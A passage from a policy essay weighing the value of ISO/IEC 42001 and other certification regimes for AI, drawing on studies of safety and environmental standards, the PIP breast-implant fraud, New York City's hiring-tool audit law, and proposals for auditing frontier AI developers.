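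Sampling is less of a problem for a developer with one main model, because an auditor can examine the whole management system around it. But the auditor still sees only some of the records, and the model may produce millions of answers a day. An independent test with a pass mark, like the one for the emergency call system, would provide better evidence about those answers than more interviews with managers.

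### Whether certified companies do less harm

Large companies began getting accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates only in 2024, so the standard is too new for good studies of its effects. Older management-system standards are the closest comparison.

The most encouraging evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) uses certification data and injury records to compare certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Workplaces that sought a certificate were already safer than average, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about another 20%.

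*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined the quality standard ISO 9001 using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were much more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This is not surprising, since ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, but it suggests that good management doesn't automatically protect people when the standard concerns something other than safety.

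Pollution resembles AI more closely, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental standard, improved compliance with government regulations. Those regulations already existed and inspectors enforced them, whereas hiring software has no rule comparable to an emissions limit.

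None of these three studies assigned certificates at random. Managers who seek one may be planning other improvements at the same time, and matching can't fully separate the effects. A study of government safety inspections in California avoids this problem because the state chose some workplaces at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. It reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Unlike ISO auditors, the inspectors could impose fines.

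These results make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 does some good. But workplace injuries are easy to recognise, and American employers have to record them and pay for many of them through insurance. A qualified applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never know, and the company pays nothing. If certification still reduced such errors by 20%, a company that had wrongly rejected 1,000 people a year would still wrongly reject 800. That improvement would be worth having, but certification would not limit how many errors a company may make.

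### A certified maker of dangerous implants

Several hundred thousand women around the world received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved PIP's quality system, as EU law required, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had never approved for medical use. The French authorities discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

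TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not examine the company's business records or test the implants. They could have inspected good procedures each time while the factory used different ones.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law gave such a firm no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. The firm did have to be alert and take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The court left patients' claims for compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany.

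French courts were more sympathetic to patients. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The French litigation focused on PIP's purchases of the approved gel, which were too small for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too. Although the certifier's duties were largely the same across the EU, whether a victim could recover money depended partly on where she sued.

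In response to the scandal, the EU now requires firms that certify high-risk medical devices to make an unannounced visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of the product. This rule would have made PIP's method much riskier, because tests of the silicone could have exposed it.

An AI company could do something similar, by accident or on purpose. It might pass an audit with one model and then switch its customers to a cheaper one while the certificate stayed valid. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires clients to report major changes to their management system, but a new model may not count as one if the procedures stay the same. A chatbot is easier to test than an implant, since an auditor can open an ordinary customer account and ask it questions without the company knowing.

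### What AI audits have shown so far

New York City has the best-studied legal requirement for AI audits. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer whose tool favours men can comply by publishing the figures, though other discrimination laws still apply.

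For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. They found 18 audit reports. Employers without a posted report were not necessarily breaking the law, since it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, and an outsider can't easily prove them wrong.

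New York City's duty to publish was precise, but it was of little use because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them and the city department responsible for enforcing it rarely checked. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

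Auditing of frontier developers is less mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Labels showing the level would be useful because buyers can't currently tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate how thorough the audit was. The proposal does not yet show that auditors can deliver the highest level.

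Much of what is needed to certify AI products, as opposed to management systems, is still missing. Kuch and Kirmes argued in 2024 that general certification procedures already existed but the tests did not, because nobody had standardised how to measure bias or robustness or what threshold to set. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed two relevant documents as under development: SC 42's guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems and JTC 21's framework for checking conformity.

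### The case for weak certification

Kuch and Kirmes call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex AI models, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The claim is too strong for properties that are easy to measure, such as how long a robot takes to stop. It is more persuasive for bias and robustness, where waiting for perfect tests could leave companies with no outside checks.

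Certification also produces records that can be used as evidence in court. Suppose a certified company's hiring tool rejects most applicants with gaps in their employment, including many women who took time off to have children. A lawyer for the applicants can ask a court for the risk assessment, the name of the manager responsible and the results of internal audits. If the manager knew about the problem and did nothing, those documents could decide the case. An uncertified company might have written nothing down. The certifier also has to keep its records for the current three-year cycle and all of the next.

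A certificate can create liability in other ways. A company that advertises one while ignoring its own procedures may be misleading its customers. The certifier may be liable for a careless audit, as in France, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to be able to pay. A note in that standard limits this requirement to damage from breaches of the organisational duties in ISO/IEC 42001 and excludes product liability, so it would not cover all the harm a faulty AI system caused.

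The same records can protect the company, either as evidence of reasonable care or under the state laws that reward compliance with a framework. Managers who expect a lawsuit may also write their risk assessments so cautiously that they reveal very little. Whether certification helps victims on balance probably depends on what the company must record. Requiring it to keep test results would help victims more than requiring it to keep a policy.

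A government that relies on certification can fix several of these weaknesses without waiting for a better standard. For the halt command, it could add this to the law:

> The regulator shall choose the auditor and pay it from a fee charged to all providers. At least once a year, the auditor shall obtain a robot through an ordinary buyer and measure how long it takes to stop. The auditor shall report any result above two seconds to the regulator within three days.

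Under this rule the manufacturer couldn't choose a lenient auditor, prepare for the visit or keep a failure confidential. The rule would work only because the halt clause contains a number.
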